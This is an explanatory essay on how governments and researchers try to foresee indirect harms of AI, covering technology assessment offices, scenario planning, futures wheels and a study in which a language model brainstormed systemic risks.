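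A few companies train the largest generative AI models, in data centres that need land, permits and electricity, so governments have something to regulate from the beginning. But employers, students and publishers decide separately how to use the models, and many indirect harms depend on those decisions. A technology assessment office might therefore estimate electricity demand quite well and still have little idea what will happen to junior jobs.

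The panel called an effect "derivative" if, among other things, the chain behind it had many links that people could alter, reverse or avoid. Each link is an opportunity to prevent harm, but these links also make such effects hard to predict. The economist Guy Black, writing when technology assessment was new, considered control over second-order consequences its central concern, but warned that the knowledge needed to anticipate them was often unavailable.

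Agencies that promote a technology tend to be too optimistic about it, and those that guard against its dangers tend to be too cautious, so the panel proposed giving assessment to a separate body with neither job. It wanted reform to begin with the federal government, because technological development, even in private industry, increasingly depended on federal money, law and policy.

### How the Office of Technology Assessment worked

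Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972, after members had complained for years that they depended on the president's experts. A 2020 history by the Congressional Research Service, *The Office of Technology Assessment*, quotes Senator Edward Bartlett's 1963 objection that committees too often took advice from the scientists who had conceived a programme and would spend the money. Arguments over a supersonic airliner, missile defence and an Alaskan oil pipeline made the problem more pressing. The OTA began work in 1974 and produced about 750 reports and papers, including several on automation.

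Blair (1994), in *Technology Assessment*, described the procedure from the inside, as one of the office's assistant directors. Together with the 1972 law, his account gives these steps for a full study:

1. **Request.** The chair of a congressional committee asked for a study, sometimes on behalf of the committee's senior minority member or a majority of its members. The office's governing board could also ask for one, as could its director after consulting the board.
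2. **Scope.** The office usually had more requests than it could handle, so its managers consulted other interested committees about priorities and worked out what the study should cover.
3. **Approval.** The board voted on the proposal and its budget. It had six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties.
4. **Advisory panel.** The office appointed a panel of technical experts and people with a stake in the result. They helped to refine the questions and find sources, and later reviewed drafts.
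5. **Research.** A small team did part of the analysis, gave other major parts to outside contractors and held workshops with more experts.
6. **Review.** As many as a hundred outsiders commented on the draft.
7. **Release.** The board certified that the office had followed a fair process and considered all the relevant interests. It didn't have to agree with the contents.

The whole process typically took 18 to 24 months and cost about $500,000, not counting overheads.

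The office didn't try to make its advisory panel agree. Blair explained that if a consensus had been possible, Congress probably wouldn't have asked for the study. Separating approval of a study's process from agreement with its conclusions also seems to have worked. Blair recalls a board member who voted to release a study of the textile industry and attacked some of its policy options in a press release the next day. Some people found this hypocritical, but Blair thought the member had done both his jobs, approving a fair study and then speaking for his constituents.

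Reports usually set out options and their likely consequences, and seldom recommended one. Jon Peha, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, explained that this appealed to Congress, which funded the work, because many members don't want to be told what to do but do want a trustworthy account of the arguments for and against each choice. Avoiding recommendations also protected an office that had to serve both parties. Many of its staff came to believe, wrongly, that the law forbade them to recommend anything.

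The office gradually moved away from its original purpose. Its basic function under the 1972 law was to give "early indications of the probable beneficial and adverse impacts" of technology. Its second director, Russell Peterson, tried to take this literally by publishing the office's own list of priorities, which included the effects of technology on productivity, inflation and employment. According to the encyclopedia entry *Office of Technology Assessment*, this was truer to the early-warning idea than serving as an adjunct to committees, but it neglected the office's other reason for existing. Peterson left after only a year. By 1994, Blair wrote, committees determined almost everything the office did. Committees mostly ask about problems they already have, so an office that works for them will tend to study effects that people have already noticed.

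### What the office found wrong with itself

For the office's twentieth anniversary, five of its staff reviewed 18 of its reports, two from each of its nine programmes, and interviewed people in Congress who used them. They published the results internally as *Policy Analysis at OTA* (1993). Programme managers chose the reports, so the sample may have been better than average. Outsiders who knew the work praised it highly, and several thought it the best of its kind in the government. The review also found faults, which are more informative than the praise.

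The weakest part was the analysis of options, which was what the office was supposed to offer. The reviewers found that about eight of the 18 reports did little or nothing to estimate the cost, effectiveness and possible unintended consequences of the options they listed. The most common methods for developing options were staff brainstorming and the project director "sitting and thinking". A report could therefore go through outside contractors, workshops and many reviewers and still end with a list of policies that few people had examined closely.

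Thirteen of the reports started from a problem and five from a technology. The reviewers rated the analysis lower in the technology reports, and suggested that current problems may be easier to understand than future ones. They acknowledged that five reports are too few to establish much. But early warning depends on studies that start from a technology, and the office was doing few of these, apparently less well than the others.

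Reports took 24 months on average, and congressional staff complained that some arrived after the pressure to legislate had built up. Faster work was possible, as with *Exploring the Moon and Mars*, which needed about six person-months under a director who had run several assessments and knew something about the subject. But one outside expert urged the office to resist requests for quick answers, because it was the only place in the federal government that could think about longer-term issues. Late reports could still be useful. In several cases, laws that Congress passed about five years after a report showed clear signs of its influence.

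The reviewers also found lapses of objectivity, most of them minor, in seven of the 18 reports. They heard no complaint that the office consistently favored one party, but they noticed that few reports included any option for reducing the federal government's role. They warned that this could look like ideological bias, a warning that mattered two years later.

### Why Congress closed it

Republicans won both houses of Congress in November 1994 and promised to shrink the government, starting with Congress. The Office of Technology Assessment closed on 29 September 1995. Its critics gave four reasons for closing it, and historians still disagree about how much each one mattered.

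The official reason for closing the office was duplication. Ron Packard, who chaired the responsible House subcommittee, admitted that it had done a good job but argued that the Congressional Research Service and Congress's auditors, now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO), could do the same work. *The OTA Legacy*, the office's farewell account, replied in effect that the auditors evaluated existing programmes and the research service gave quick answers, while only the office offered long technical studies. Later events support the office's argument, because by 2001 Congress was paying the GAO to try technology assessment, which would have been unnecessary if someone had already been doing it.

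Cost alone explains little about the closure of the Office of Technology Assessment. *Fact Sheet Office of Technology Assessment*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, puts the office's 1995 budget at $22 million and its staff at around 200, and attributes the closure to a political pledge to cut legislative staff. Representative Henry Hyde supported a plan to preserve the office's function by moving it into the Congressional Research Service for $15 million. The plan failed, which suggests that party leaders wanted to abolish an agency more than they wanted to cut a third of its budget.

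The accusation of bias went back at least to the office's work on the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's proposed shield against ballistic missiles. In a 1984 paper, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, praised the office's quality controls but accused some of its staff of trying to discredit the shield. The office's director had asked three analysts to review the office's study of the shield, and they commended it. Heritage objected that all three were unsympathetic to missile defence. Rush Holt, a physicist who later served in Congress as a Democrat, argued that the office had simply seen that the technology wouldn't work as claimed. The United States never built the shield that Reagan described, which supports the office's technical judgement but doesn't show that every part of its study was fair.

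Supporters and opponents complained that the office was slow. Robert Walker, a former Republican chairman of the House science committee, said in 2001 that too many reports had arrived well after the decisions they were meant to inform.

None of these complaints was new in 1995. *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*, written while the office was under threat, points out that they closely resembled concerns from before the office existed. They therefore can't explain the timing of its closure, which was probably due to the change of party control. Few members fought to keep the office, perhaps because it was slow and its support was narrow, coming mainly from the committees it worked for. Congress never repealed the 1972 law, and in 2019 the House voted to spend $6 million on reviving the office, but the final budget included nothing for it.

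### Public assessment of AI today

In the United States, the GAO now does most of this work. It began with a 2002 study of biometric technology at borders and had published 16 technology assessments by the end of 2019, fewer than one a year. In 2019 it created a larger science and technology team, which it planned to expand from 49 people to as many as 140.

In April 2025 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) published an assessment of generative AI's environmental and human effects. It found that training and running the models can take a great deal of electricity and water, but that developers generally don't disclose how much. Most estimates covered the energy used for training, and few covered water. The GAO also listed five risks to people: unsafe systems, lack of accountability, loss of privacy, weak cybersecurity and unintended bias. It cautioned that definitive statements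 were hard to make because the technology was changing quickly and companies kept important technical details private. Its policy options included leaving things as they were and encouraging developers to report more data.

This is a sound account of first-order effects, and governments need one. But most of the five risks concern systems that fail or that people misuse, so indirect harms don't clearly fit anywhere on the list. The shortage of data is also partly due to assessors' limited legal powers. The old office's board could subpoena witnesses and documents, and government agencies had to give the office information on request. An assessor who depends on what AI companies choose to publish will know least about what those companies prefer not to disclose.

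Several European parliaments set up their own offices in the 1980s and 1990s, partly on the American model, and most of them stayed open after the American office closed. The British Parliament's office is known for four-page briefings, short enough that a busy member might read them. The German parliament hires a research institute to run its office. Denmark's Board of Technology became famous for asking panels of ordinary citizens to question experts and write their own conclusions. Like the American office, it lost its state funding, but it has continued since 2012 as a private foundation.

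The German office showed that an assessment needn't take two years. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, and by April 2023 the office had published a background paper on it for the parliament, covering how language models work, their uses in education and research, and their possible wider effects. Five months after a product's release, assessors can describe plausible responses to it but can't yet observe many, which is the trade-off the 1969 panel described for technologies that spread through separate decisions. In 2024 the network that links the European offices devoted its joint report to AI and democracy.

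The newest body is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the United Nations General Assembly created in August 2025. Its 40 members serve as individuals, not as representatives of their governments. The panel is to summarise existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI once a year, excluding military uses. The Assembly asked for reports that are relevant to policy but don't prescribe it, which is close to the old American rule about options. The panel presents them to a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with meetings set for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Because it relies on published research, the panel will usually learn of an indirect harm only after somebody has studied it, so it is better suited to settling what governments agree on than to giving early warning.

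### Reach, timing and power

Public offices can study second-order effects, but their usual procedure doesn't lead them to do so. Richard Sclove, in a report for the Wilson Center in Washington, criticised the Office of Technology Assessment for missing the social effects that arise when seemingly unrelated technologies interact, and for saying too little about how one technology can set off a chain of further changes. The National Academy of Sciences panel had warned about the same weakness before the office existed. It persisted because a committee asks about one subject, the office appoints experts in that subject, and their report answers the question. For example, an assessment of AI and education will go to experts in those fields, who have no reason to mention the supply of memory chips.

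An office could correct for this by sometimes starting from a group of people or a shared system, as the panel suggested. It could ask what might make a phone, a first job or a local newspaper harder to get over the next five years, and trace each answer to its causes. That would probably have needed a director with the freedom Peterson wanted, since few committee chairs will request a study of a problem nobody has complained about yet.

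Timing is harder to fix, because the right moment differs from one effect to another. A faster report reaches legislators while they still have options, but with less evidence about how people are responding. The panel recommended both occasional snapshots and continuous monitoring, but parliamentary offices have mostly produced snapshots. If railways are any guide, a single good report in a technology's twentieth year would miss most of the important effects. A short paper on the same question every year or two, with a check of the previous paper's findings, might be more useful than a single long study and needn't cost more.

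These offices have no power of their own to ban, tax or delay a product. An assessment office would have had no vote on leaded petrol, but it would have produced a better report, and it could have used its own budget to commission research from people with no commercial interest in the product. The 1969 panel also expected assessments to work partly through public opinion, since even companies that care mainly about profit respond to criticism in the press.

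Defenders of technology assessment answer that much of this criticism misjudges its purpose. They say it is meant to inform choices rather than predict the future, so counting correct predictions would be an unfair test. The 1972 law describes the office's findings as only one factor in Congress's decisions. Blair thought that just explaining the context of a problem clearly could be an enormous help, and a member of Congress who understands a technology may ask better questions at a hearing even if every forecast in the report turns out wrong.

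The defence is reasonable but only partly succeeds. The same law also asked for early indications of probable impacts, which are predictions. And if the office existed to clarify choices, barely analysing the options in nearly half of the sampled reports is a worse failure than missing a forecast. Comparing options also requires prediction. A legislature that wants to protect households from the cost of powering data centres might charge the centres more for electricity or make them build their own supply. To compare those policies, it would have to estimate how the companies would respond, including whether they would move elsewhere.

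## Scenario planning

A government deciding who should pay for data centres' electricity can't know how the companies will respond, but it can prepare for several responses. A *scenario* is a consistent account of one possible future, which people use to prepare rather than to predict. Planners usually write several, often without assigning them probabilities. They then look for a decision that would be tolerable in all of them, or one they could reverse.

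### How planners build a set

Suppose a state has to decide whether to build a power station for new data centres (the example is invented). A common method has six steps:

1. Choose a decision that somebody has to make. Here it is whether to build the station.
2. List the forces that could affect the result, such as demand for AI, the efficiency of chips, gas prices and local opposition.
3. Separate what is nearly certain from what isn't. Data centres that are almost finished will need power, but nobody knows how many more will follow.
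4. Pick the two uncertainties that matter most and cross them, which gives four futures.
5. Write out each future as a story that explains who did what, and why.
6. Name early signs that would show which future is arriving, such as companies ordering their own gas turbines or cancelling leases.

| | Companies rely on the grid | Companies build their own supply |
|---|---|---|
| **AI demand keeps growing** | The state needs the station | The station stands half idle, and gas gets dearer for everyone |
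| **AI demand stalls** | Households pay for a station that nobody needs | The station stands idle, and so do the companies' own plants |

If the state built the station only after companies had signed contracts to pay for it whether or not they used it, households would avoid the cost of an idle station. They would still be exposed to higher gas prices, a risk the planners might have missed if they hadn't written out the top right-hand scenario.

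### Shell and the oil crisis

The oil company Shell made scenarios famous. Pierre Wack, who directed Shell's scenario work from 1971 to 1981, described it in *Scenarios* (Wack, 1985). Shell had been planning with a computer system that projected six years ahead and assumed current trends would continue. Wack's first experiment, at Shell's French subsidiary, was a two-by-two grid that crossed the supply of natural gas with the possibility that France would open up its oil market. It disappointed him because combining two obvious uncertainties produced only obvious and conflicting strategies. *Living in the Futures* (Wilkinson and Kupers, 2013), a history by two former Shell employees, notes that such grids were never central at Shell. Peter Schwartz, who ran the scenario team in the early 1980s, popularised them later as a consultant.

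Wack put more weight on the third step, separating the near-certain from the uncertain. His analogy was heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges. Anyone who knows the rain has fallen knows that something extraordinary will happen at the foot of the Himalayas within two days, and at Benares several days after that.

To find the equivalent for oil, his team worked out what each producing country's government would do in its own interest. Saudi Arabia had vast reserves but would soon earn more than it could usefully spend, while Indonesia could have spent the money but lacked the reserves. According to Wack, no country had both ample reserves and ample use for the revenue, so none had reason to keep expanding production as fast as buyers expected. He concluded that a disruption was close to inevitable, and that only its date, size and people's reactions to it were uncertain. An early sign came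 in February 1972, when the Saudi oil minister suggested that oil left in the ground might be worth more than money in the bank.

In September 1972 the team showed Shell's top managers six scenarios. Three had a disruption in about 1975, when an agreement on oil prices came up for renegotiation, and differed in whether companies, governments or nobody dealt with it. The other three assumed that there would be enough oil, mainly to show managers how much they were taking for granted. The team called one of these "three miracles" because it required oil companies to find huge reserves in every region at once, producers to sell as much as consumers wanted, and no war or accident to interrupt supply. Shell's explorers gave each region about a 30% chance of having enough oil. If there were three regions and their chances were independent, the chance that all three had enough would be under 3%.

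In October 1973 Arab producers cut output and imposed an embargo, and the price of oil roughly quadrupled. Shell's scenarios had correctly anticipated that the shortage would have a political cause, not a geological one, but they got the date wrong by about two years and underestimated the price increase. *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition* (Jefferson, 2022), a memoir by the man who became Shell's chief economist in January 1974, reports that the highest price in the January 1973 scenarios was $6.15 a barrel. By the time he arrived, the official price of Saudi oil was nearly $12.

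### How much credit the scenarios deserve

Wilkinson and Kupers interviewed almost every surviving member of Shell's scenario team and found no solid example of Shell anticipating events better than other companies did, although the management magazine strategy+business credits the team with warning directors of the 1973 oil crisis, the 1979 price shock, the 1986 price collapse and the fall of the Soviet Union. They think that scenarios about a particular project or country led to better decisions, but that the global ones helped only indirectly. *Scenario Planning, Cognition, and Strategic Investment Decisions in a Turbulent Environment* (Vecchiato, 2019) followed Shell's ventures in Russia from 1994 to 2016 and found that the company's scenarios missed some major developments.

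Shell wasn't the only oil company to expect trouble in the 1970s. The historian Jenny Andersson, in *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), mentions a BP study that predicted producers would limit supply, and Turnbull (2022), in *'No Solution to the Immediate Crisis'*, notes that other oil companies warned governments too. Inside Shell, Wack found that no more than a third of the important decision centres were acting on his 1972 scenarios. Managers came round fully only when the embargo began, too late for the scenarios to serve as a warning. Turnbull cites another historian, Bretton Fosbrook, who doubts that the scenarios affected Shell's operations much, but Turnbull found evidence in Wack's papers that they had some influence.

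Some of that influence cost Shell money. The early scenarios suggested that expensive oil would make coal and nuclear power attractive, and in 1973 Shell bought half of a company with a new type of reactor. Shell sold its half in 1981 after deciding that nobody could build the reactor profitably. Managers can therefore draw the wrong conclusion about what to buy from a scenario that is right about the crisis.

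Andersson found almost nothing in the archive about the environmental effects of burning fossil fuels, and concluded that Shell's planners didn't use scenarios to discuss carbon dioxide in the atmosphere until the late 1980s. They did pay attention to environmental protest, because it threatened projects. This follows from the method's first step, since planners who start from a company's decision will look for threats to the company, and will notice harm to outsiders mainly when those outsiders might oppose the company.

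### Experiments on judgement

Shell's history can't show whether scenarios work, because nobody knows how the company would have done without them. Experiments can at least compare people's judgements with and without scenarios, but few exist. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) reports a literature search that found only three, all on students.

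Two experiments produced conflicting results on whether scenarios reduce overconfidence. Paul Schoemaker reported in 1993 that MBA students gave wider ranges for quantities such as profit margins after working with scenarios, which suggests that they had become less confident. In 1996 Kuhn and Sniezek asked psychology undergraduates to forecast things like world population and Chicago's murder rate over five decades. Students who had read one or more scenarios were *more* confident than a control group. Schoemaker had no control group, but his students knew more about the topics they were asked about than Kuhn and Sniezek's did. In a third experiment, *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (2013), Meissner and Wulf tested 252 graduate management students. Scenario planning reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same options are worded differently. It also improved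 decision quality more than traditional planning tools did, although the students rated that quality themselves.

Phadnis and colleagues then worked with real experts in three one-day workshops on American transport projects such as highways, ports and rail lines. Each expert judged the projects beforehand, after studying one scenario, and after hearing about all the scenarios. In the second workshop, about 70% of the judgements changed, but average confidence barely moved, from 81.1% to 81.4%. The first workshop showed no clear change in confidence either.

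Experts given a single scenario tended to shift in favour of projects that suited it. When they changed their minds about such a project, 63% of the changes were in its favour, compared with 47% of changes overall. Experts who had started out certain were about half as likely to change their minds as the whole group, so the method had the least effect on the people who might have needed it most.

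Recommendations in the third workshop shifted towards flexibility. The share for committing to specific projects, the least flexible option, fell from 65% to 50%. If the effect is real, it is useful, since flexible plans suit an uncertain future. But the workshops had no control groups, so a day of discussion without scenarios might have had the same effect. Participants could also see from the questionnaire which options were more flexible, and the 351 recommendations came from only 27 experts.

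In the laboratory experiment described in *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (2017), people chose a strategy for managing a fishery using software that presented the future either as scenarios or as a forecast. The scenario group more often chose strategies that did well across the whole range of uncertainty, apparently because they paid more attention to the worst cases. *Overcoming strategic persistence*, also a laboratory study, similarly found that players of a business simulation who used scenarios were more willing to abandon a strategy that had stopped working.

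In *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science*, Derbyshire, Belton and colleagues called the need for evidence pressing. In a 2023 reply to commentators, Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues mentioned three more controlled experiments whose results had not yet been published. All the completed studies measured confidence, bias or choice, and none tested whether people who use scenarios foresee more of what later happens.

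### Scenarios about AI

In summer 2024 Aspen Digital, a programme of the Aspen Institute, gathered technologists, historians, artists and philosophers to imagine how AI might change society over the next 50 years. Aspen Digital's *Second and Third Order Effects of A.I* (2025) sorts the results into five themes, including work, education and democracy, and adds recommendations. Few exercises have focused so closely on indirect effects, but nobody can check most of the results for decades.

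*Future Risks of Frontier AI* (2023), from the British Government Office for Science, sets out five scenarios for 2030 that differ in how capable AI becomes, who controls it and how widely people use it. One is about disruption to jobs, and in another, "AI Disappoints", progress falls short of expectations. Three years later, "AI Disappoints" looks very unlikely. Setting out several scenarios makes it possible to rule one out in this way, which is a modest success.

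Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger asked a wider range of people. For *Anticipating Impacts* (2024), 119 news readers, content creators and technology developers wrote short stories about harm from generative AI in the news, and the researchers compared the harms each group described. In a companion study, 106 Americans wrote about personal chatbots. Members of the public know things about their own lives that experts don't, which should help predict how people will respond. But the result is still a long list without probabilities, and it has the same weakness as the early predictions about the telephone.

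Some AI researchers instead write a single detailed story, which is easier to check. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year forecast of AI's progress. It was more accurate about the technology than about people's responses to it. Kokotajlo correctly predicted that chatbots would become popular and that capable AI assistants would arrive by 2026. He also predicted that by then AI-driven propaganda and censorship would divide the internet into four territories, controlled by the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Vladimir Putin. China's internet was already largely separate in 2021. Russia blocked several Western platforms in 2022, but because of the war in Ukraine rather than AI. The Western left and right still share most of their platforms.

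Kokotajlo and four co-authors published a more detailed scenario, *AI 2027*, in April 2025. In early 2026, Kokotajlo and a colleague graded its predictions for 2025 and estimated that progress on the measures they could quantify had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. Few scenario writers check their own work. Their review mostly covered what AI could do, though, and included little about its effects on people.

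In a simulation game, several players create the scenario by responding to one another, rather than one author writing it. In Intelligence Rising, players act as leaders of governments and AI companies. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on the experience of people who ran 43 games over four years. Races between players tended to be destabilising, and players often reached international agreements that proved fragile. In principle, games are well suited to exploring indirect harms, because players must deal with the effects of one another's adaptations. But the designers decide which moves are possible, and nobody in this game plays a phone buyer or a trainee. The findings also rely on facilitators' recollections, so they are more useful as a source of ideas than as evidence about real governments.

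### The trouble with vivid stories

Adding detail to a story makes it less likely to come true, but often makes it seem more likely. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this at a 1982 forecasting conference with 115 participants, mostly professional analysts. They asked some participants how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked others how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would break off relations. The combination can't be more likely than the break in relations alone, yet participants gave it an average probability of 0.47%, compared with 0.14% for the break alone.

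Defenders of scenarios can reply that presenting several stories makes any one of them less persuasive. The transport workshops partly support this, because the experts' confidence didn't rise once they had heard about every scenario, but the undergraduates' forecasts are evidence against it. A more dependable remedy is to estimate how likely each step in a story is before judging the whole, as Wack's team did with the three miracles. If each of five steps has a 70% chance given the steps before it, the chance that all five happen is only 17%.

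### Do imagined harms distract from present ones?

*Anticipatory ethics* is the attempt to identify a technology's ethical problems early enough to change its design. Critics object that when scholars assume very powerful AI, they repeat the companies' marketing and draw attention away from harm happening now. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann similarly complained in 2007 that writers on nanotechnology would begin an argument with "if this became possible" and drop the "if" a few pages later, leaving readers worried about a problem that may never exist.

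Seth Lazar, also a philosopher, answers these critics in *Anticipatory AI Ethics* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. He argues that claims about what would follow if AI gained some ability can't plausibly add to the hype, as long as they are properly conditional. He also thinks that early warnings have worked. Researchers showed that careless use of machine learning would discriminate against minorities, and he credits them with keeping the harm smaller than it would have been. He may be right, but he doesn't compare this outcome with what happened in places where people ignored the warnings, so it is hard to rule out that researchers overestimated the danger.

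Lazar says it is an empirical question whether concern about one problem reduces concern about another. In three survey experiments with 10,800 people, published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that reading about existential risk from AI made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. This is good evidence about public opinion, but it doesn't settle whether research money or legislators' time works the same way, since those are more obviously limited than public concern.

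Lazar agrees with the criticism that people who study only the worst outcomes have no advice for the more likely worlds in which AI doesn't kill everyone but still changes society irreversibly. Most indirect harms would occur in those worlds. He recommends staying within a "technological horizon", meaning futures that people can reasonably understand from today's AI and institutions. For example, a few large platforms already dominate the digital economy, so AI agents that act on users' behalf could concentrate power further. He treats this as a hazard to design against rather than a prediction.

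Keeping to the time horizon limits speculation because it lets planners treat society as roughly fixed, but this makes indirect harm harder to anticipate. The assumption should work for people's first responses to a technology, and less well for the responses that follow from those. Lazar concedes that for AI powerful enough to transform every part of society at once, the greater risk is imagining that only the AI changes.

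## Mapping chains of consequences, by people and by AI

Imagining how society will change along with the AI means asking how people will respond to it, and then how others will respond to them. Several methods do this by starting from one deployment and tracing its consequences outwards. These methods are quick and inexpensive, and they direct attention to second-order effects, which *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes as often neglected. But they identify far more possible consequences than anyone can use.

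### The futures wheel

Jerome Glenn invented the *futures wheel* in 1971, as a graduate student in education. It needs only paper, a pen and some imagination. Bengston (2015), in *The Futures Wheel*, recommended it to people who manage natural resources, and the United Nations Development Programme teaches it in UNDP's *Introduction to the Futures Wheel*. Glenn (2021), in *The Futures Wheel*, gives these steps for a group:

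1. Write a trend or event in the middle of the page.
2. Ask what follows from it, and write the answers in a ring around it.
3. Forget the middle for now. Take each answer in the first ring and ask what follows from that, which gives a second ring.
4. Continue outwards until the picture is useful. Three rings are usually enough.
5. Go back over the wheel and remove whatever looks unrealistic.

Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks*, applied the method to a companion chatbot, which offers conversation and emotional support at any hour. One branch might run like this (the first two steps are invented, and the third comes from the study):

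- First ring: lonely people talk to the chatbot in the evening instead of ringing a friend.
- Second ring: their friends get out of the habit of helping, and of asking for help themselves.
- Third ring: traditional social support networks weaken.

The third step is an indirect harm, because someone who has never used a chatbot could lose a spouse and find fewer friends ready to help.

Some branches lead back to the middle. In Glenn's example, a new highway brings more drivers, then more congestion, then more highways. Other branches contradict each other. A wheel made for the US National Security Agency about its growing dependence on software listed both "more control" and "less control" as consequences. Glenn thinks such contradictions can be a strength of the method, because they show that the result depends on how managers react.

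### Too many consequences

Suppose a group thinks of six consequences at every step. The three rings then hold 6, 36 and 216 consequences. If each link has a probability of 0.5 given the links before it, any three-step chain has a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. On average, 27 of the 216 consequences in the outer ring would happen, but the wheel doesn't show which ones. Real wheels are nearly as crowded. One that Fröhling and colleagues published for the chatbot has 19 consequences in the first ring, 60 in the second and 100 in the third.

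The hard part is choosing among the consequences. Glenn acknowledges that the futures wheel makes it hard to tell how likely each one is and when it would happen, and that a group can mistake a correlation for a cause.

Under the simplest filter, which the futurist Peter Wagschal called the "rule of unanimity," a consequence goes on the wheel only if everyone in the group finds it plausible. This keeps out wild speculation, but also anything that only one person knows enough to believe. For example, a nurse might be the only one in the group who has seen patients stop calling their families.

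*Cross-impact analysis*, which Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer developed in the 1960s, takes more work. A panel gives each event a probability, then estimates for each pair of events how much one would change the probability of the other. Suppose the panel thinks there is a 50% chance that many people come to rely on chatbots for support. It puts the chance that health services cut counselling at 40% if that happens and 20% if it doesn't. The overall chance of cuts is then 30%. Once every pair is done, the analyst can see which events affect many others and so deserve attention first.

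The method also exposes inconsistent estimates. The panel's three numbers imply a two-thirds chance that many people rely on chatbots if health services cut counselling. A panel that answers "90%" when asked directly has contradicted itself. But ten events need 90 judgements, and all 258 consequences on the imaginary wheel would need 66,306, so somebody still has to make a shortlist first.

### Playing the people who will adapt

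A wheel asks what happens next without asking who makes it happen. *Red-teaming of second-order effects* starts with the people. Members of a group take the roles of those who will adapt to a technology, such as competitors, suppliers, regulators and people who will try to game it, and each works out the most sensible response. For the companion chatbot, the first round might produce these moves (all invented):

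- A rival company makes its own chatbot more affectionate and harder to leave.
- A health insurer pays for fewer counselling sessions, because its members have a cheap alternative.
- A regulator requires age checks, so teenagers move to apps that ignore the rule.
- A marketer works out how to get products recommended in the middle of sad conversations.

In the second round, the players respond to each other. Counsellors who have lost clients because of the insurer's decision leave the profession. If the chatbot's maker later doubles the price, users have fewer counsellors to go back to.

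In AI companies, by contrast, red-teaming usually means trying to make a model produce dangerous or false output. A model could pass every such test and the insurer would still cut counselling. Output testing also misses some harms to the users themselves. *CIRCLE* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI in real use, points out that the psychological effects of over-reliance on chatbots "do not result from any single output" but build up over many conversations. Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia (2026), in *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks*, add that automated red-teaming depends on predefined threats.

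Some documented exercises do part of this. In Judgment Call, a card game published in 2019, players write imaginary reviews of an AI product, such as a one-star review from someone worried about privacy. In *empathy mapping*, a team picks one person affected by the product and writes down what they see, hear, say, do, think and feel. Both exercises help a team imagine somebody's first reaction, but participants don't respond to each other's moves. In Intelligence Rising, players do respond to each other, but they represent governments and AI companies. An exercise on indirect harm would need participants to imagine the reactions of affected people and respond to each other's moves, and it would need a role for someone like the insurer.

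### Wheels filled in by a language model

Fröhling and colleagues tested whether a language model could do the brainstorming. Besides the chatbot, they chose three less mature uses of AI: a soft toy that answers children's science questions, a "griefbot" that imitates a dead relative, and an imaginary app that matches people who want to die with providers of assisted dying. Six copies of GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, worked on each wheel separately, each instructed to take its own attitude to AI, from alarmed to enthusiastic. In a pilot without these attitudes, more than 90% of the consequences in the third ring were risks, so the balance between positive and negative consequences depended heavily on the researchers' instructions.

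The researchers made 30 wheels for each use. The average number of consequences per wheel ranged from 86 for the toy to 110 for the griefbot. The model then sorted the consequences into risks and benefits and removed duplicates, which left 27 to 47 distinct risks.

For comparison, 42 experts and 42 laypeople each filled in wheels alone at a computer. Teachers worked on the toy, for example, and psychologists on the griefbot. Of these 84 people, 36 could use AI suggestions. Another 290 experts then rated the risks without knowing whether they came from a person or the model. Of these experts, 170 rated risks from the model and 120 rated risks from people.

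The raters judged whether each risk was "systemic", using a definition adapted from the EU's rules for general-purpose AI. It covers significant effects on international markets, or on public health, safety, rights or society as a whole, that can spread at scale. By the study's main count, 93% of the model's risks were systemic. For most groups of people working without AI, the share was between 12% and 43%. With AI's help, it was between 24% and 63%.

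Averages of the individual ratings, which the study gives for three of the four uses, show a smaller gap:

| AI use | Measure | Model | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy | "Systemic" ratings | 86% | 68% | 54% |
| Toy | Likelihood (1 to 5) | 3.79 | 3.71 | 3.46 |
| Griefbot | "Systemic" ratings | 78% | 52% | 66% |
| Griefbot | Likelihood (1 to 5) | 3.71 | 3.12 | 3.75 |
| Death app | "Systemic" ratings | 78% | 63% | 63% |
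| Death app | Likelihood (1 to 5) | 3.79 | 3.81 | 3.69 |

The main count probably looks more dramatic because it treats each risk as either systemic or not, however closely the raters were divided.

Fröhling and colleagues write in their abstract that raters judged the experts' risks more likely than the model's. The table doesn't support this, because the model's risks scored about the same or higher on likelihood. They also scored higher on severity for all three uses. These averages seem to combine the experts' risks with the laypeople's, and they leave out the chatbot, so the claim could still hold for some of the experts' lists, but it would be unwise to rely on it.

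The model also had an advantage on scope. For the third ring, it was told to give systemic consequences and was given nearly the same definition that the raters used. Its wording fits that request, with support networks that weaken "globally" and communication abilities that weaken "at scale". One of the experts wrote that people become even lonelier than before, which may describe the same harm without specifying its scale.

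The instructions also required the model to state each consequence as a certainty, so its lists don't show which chains are weak. Many of the risks don't mention anyone who changes their behaviour. For example, the list for the death app includes "Ethical decay spreads widely through societies", from which a reader can't work out what to watch for or whom to warn.

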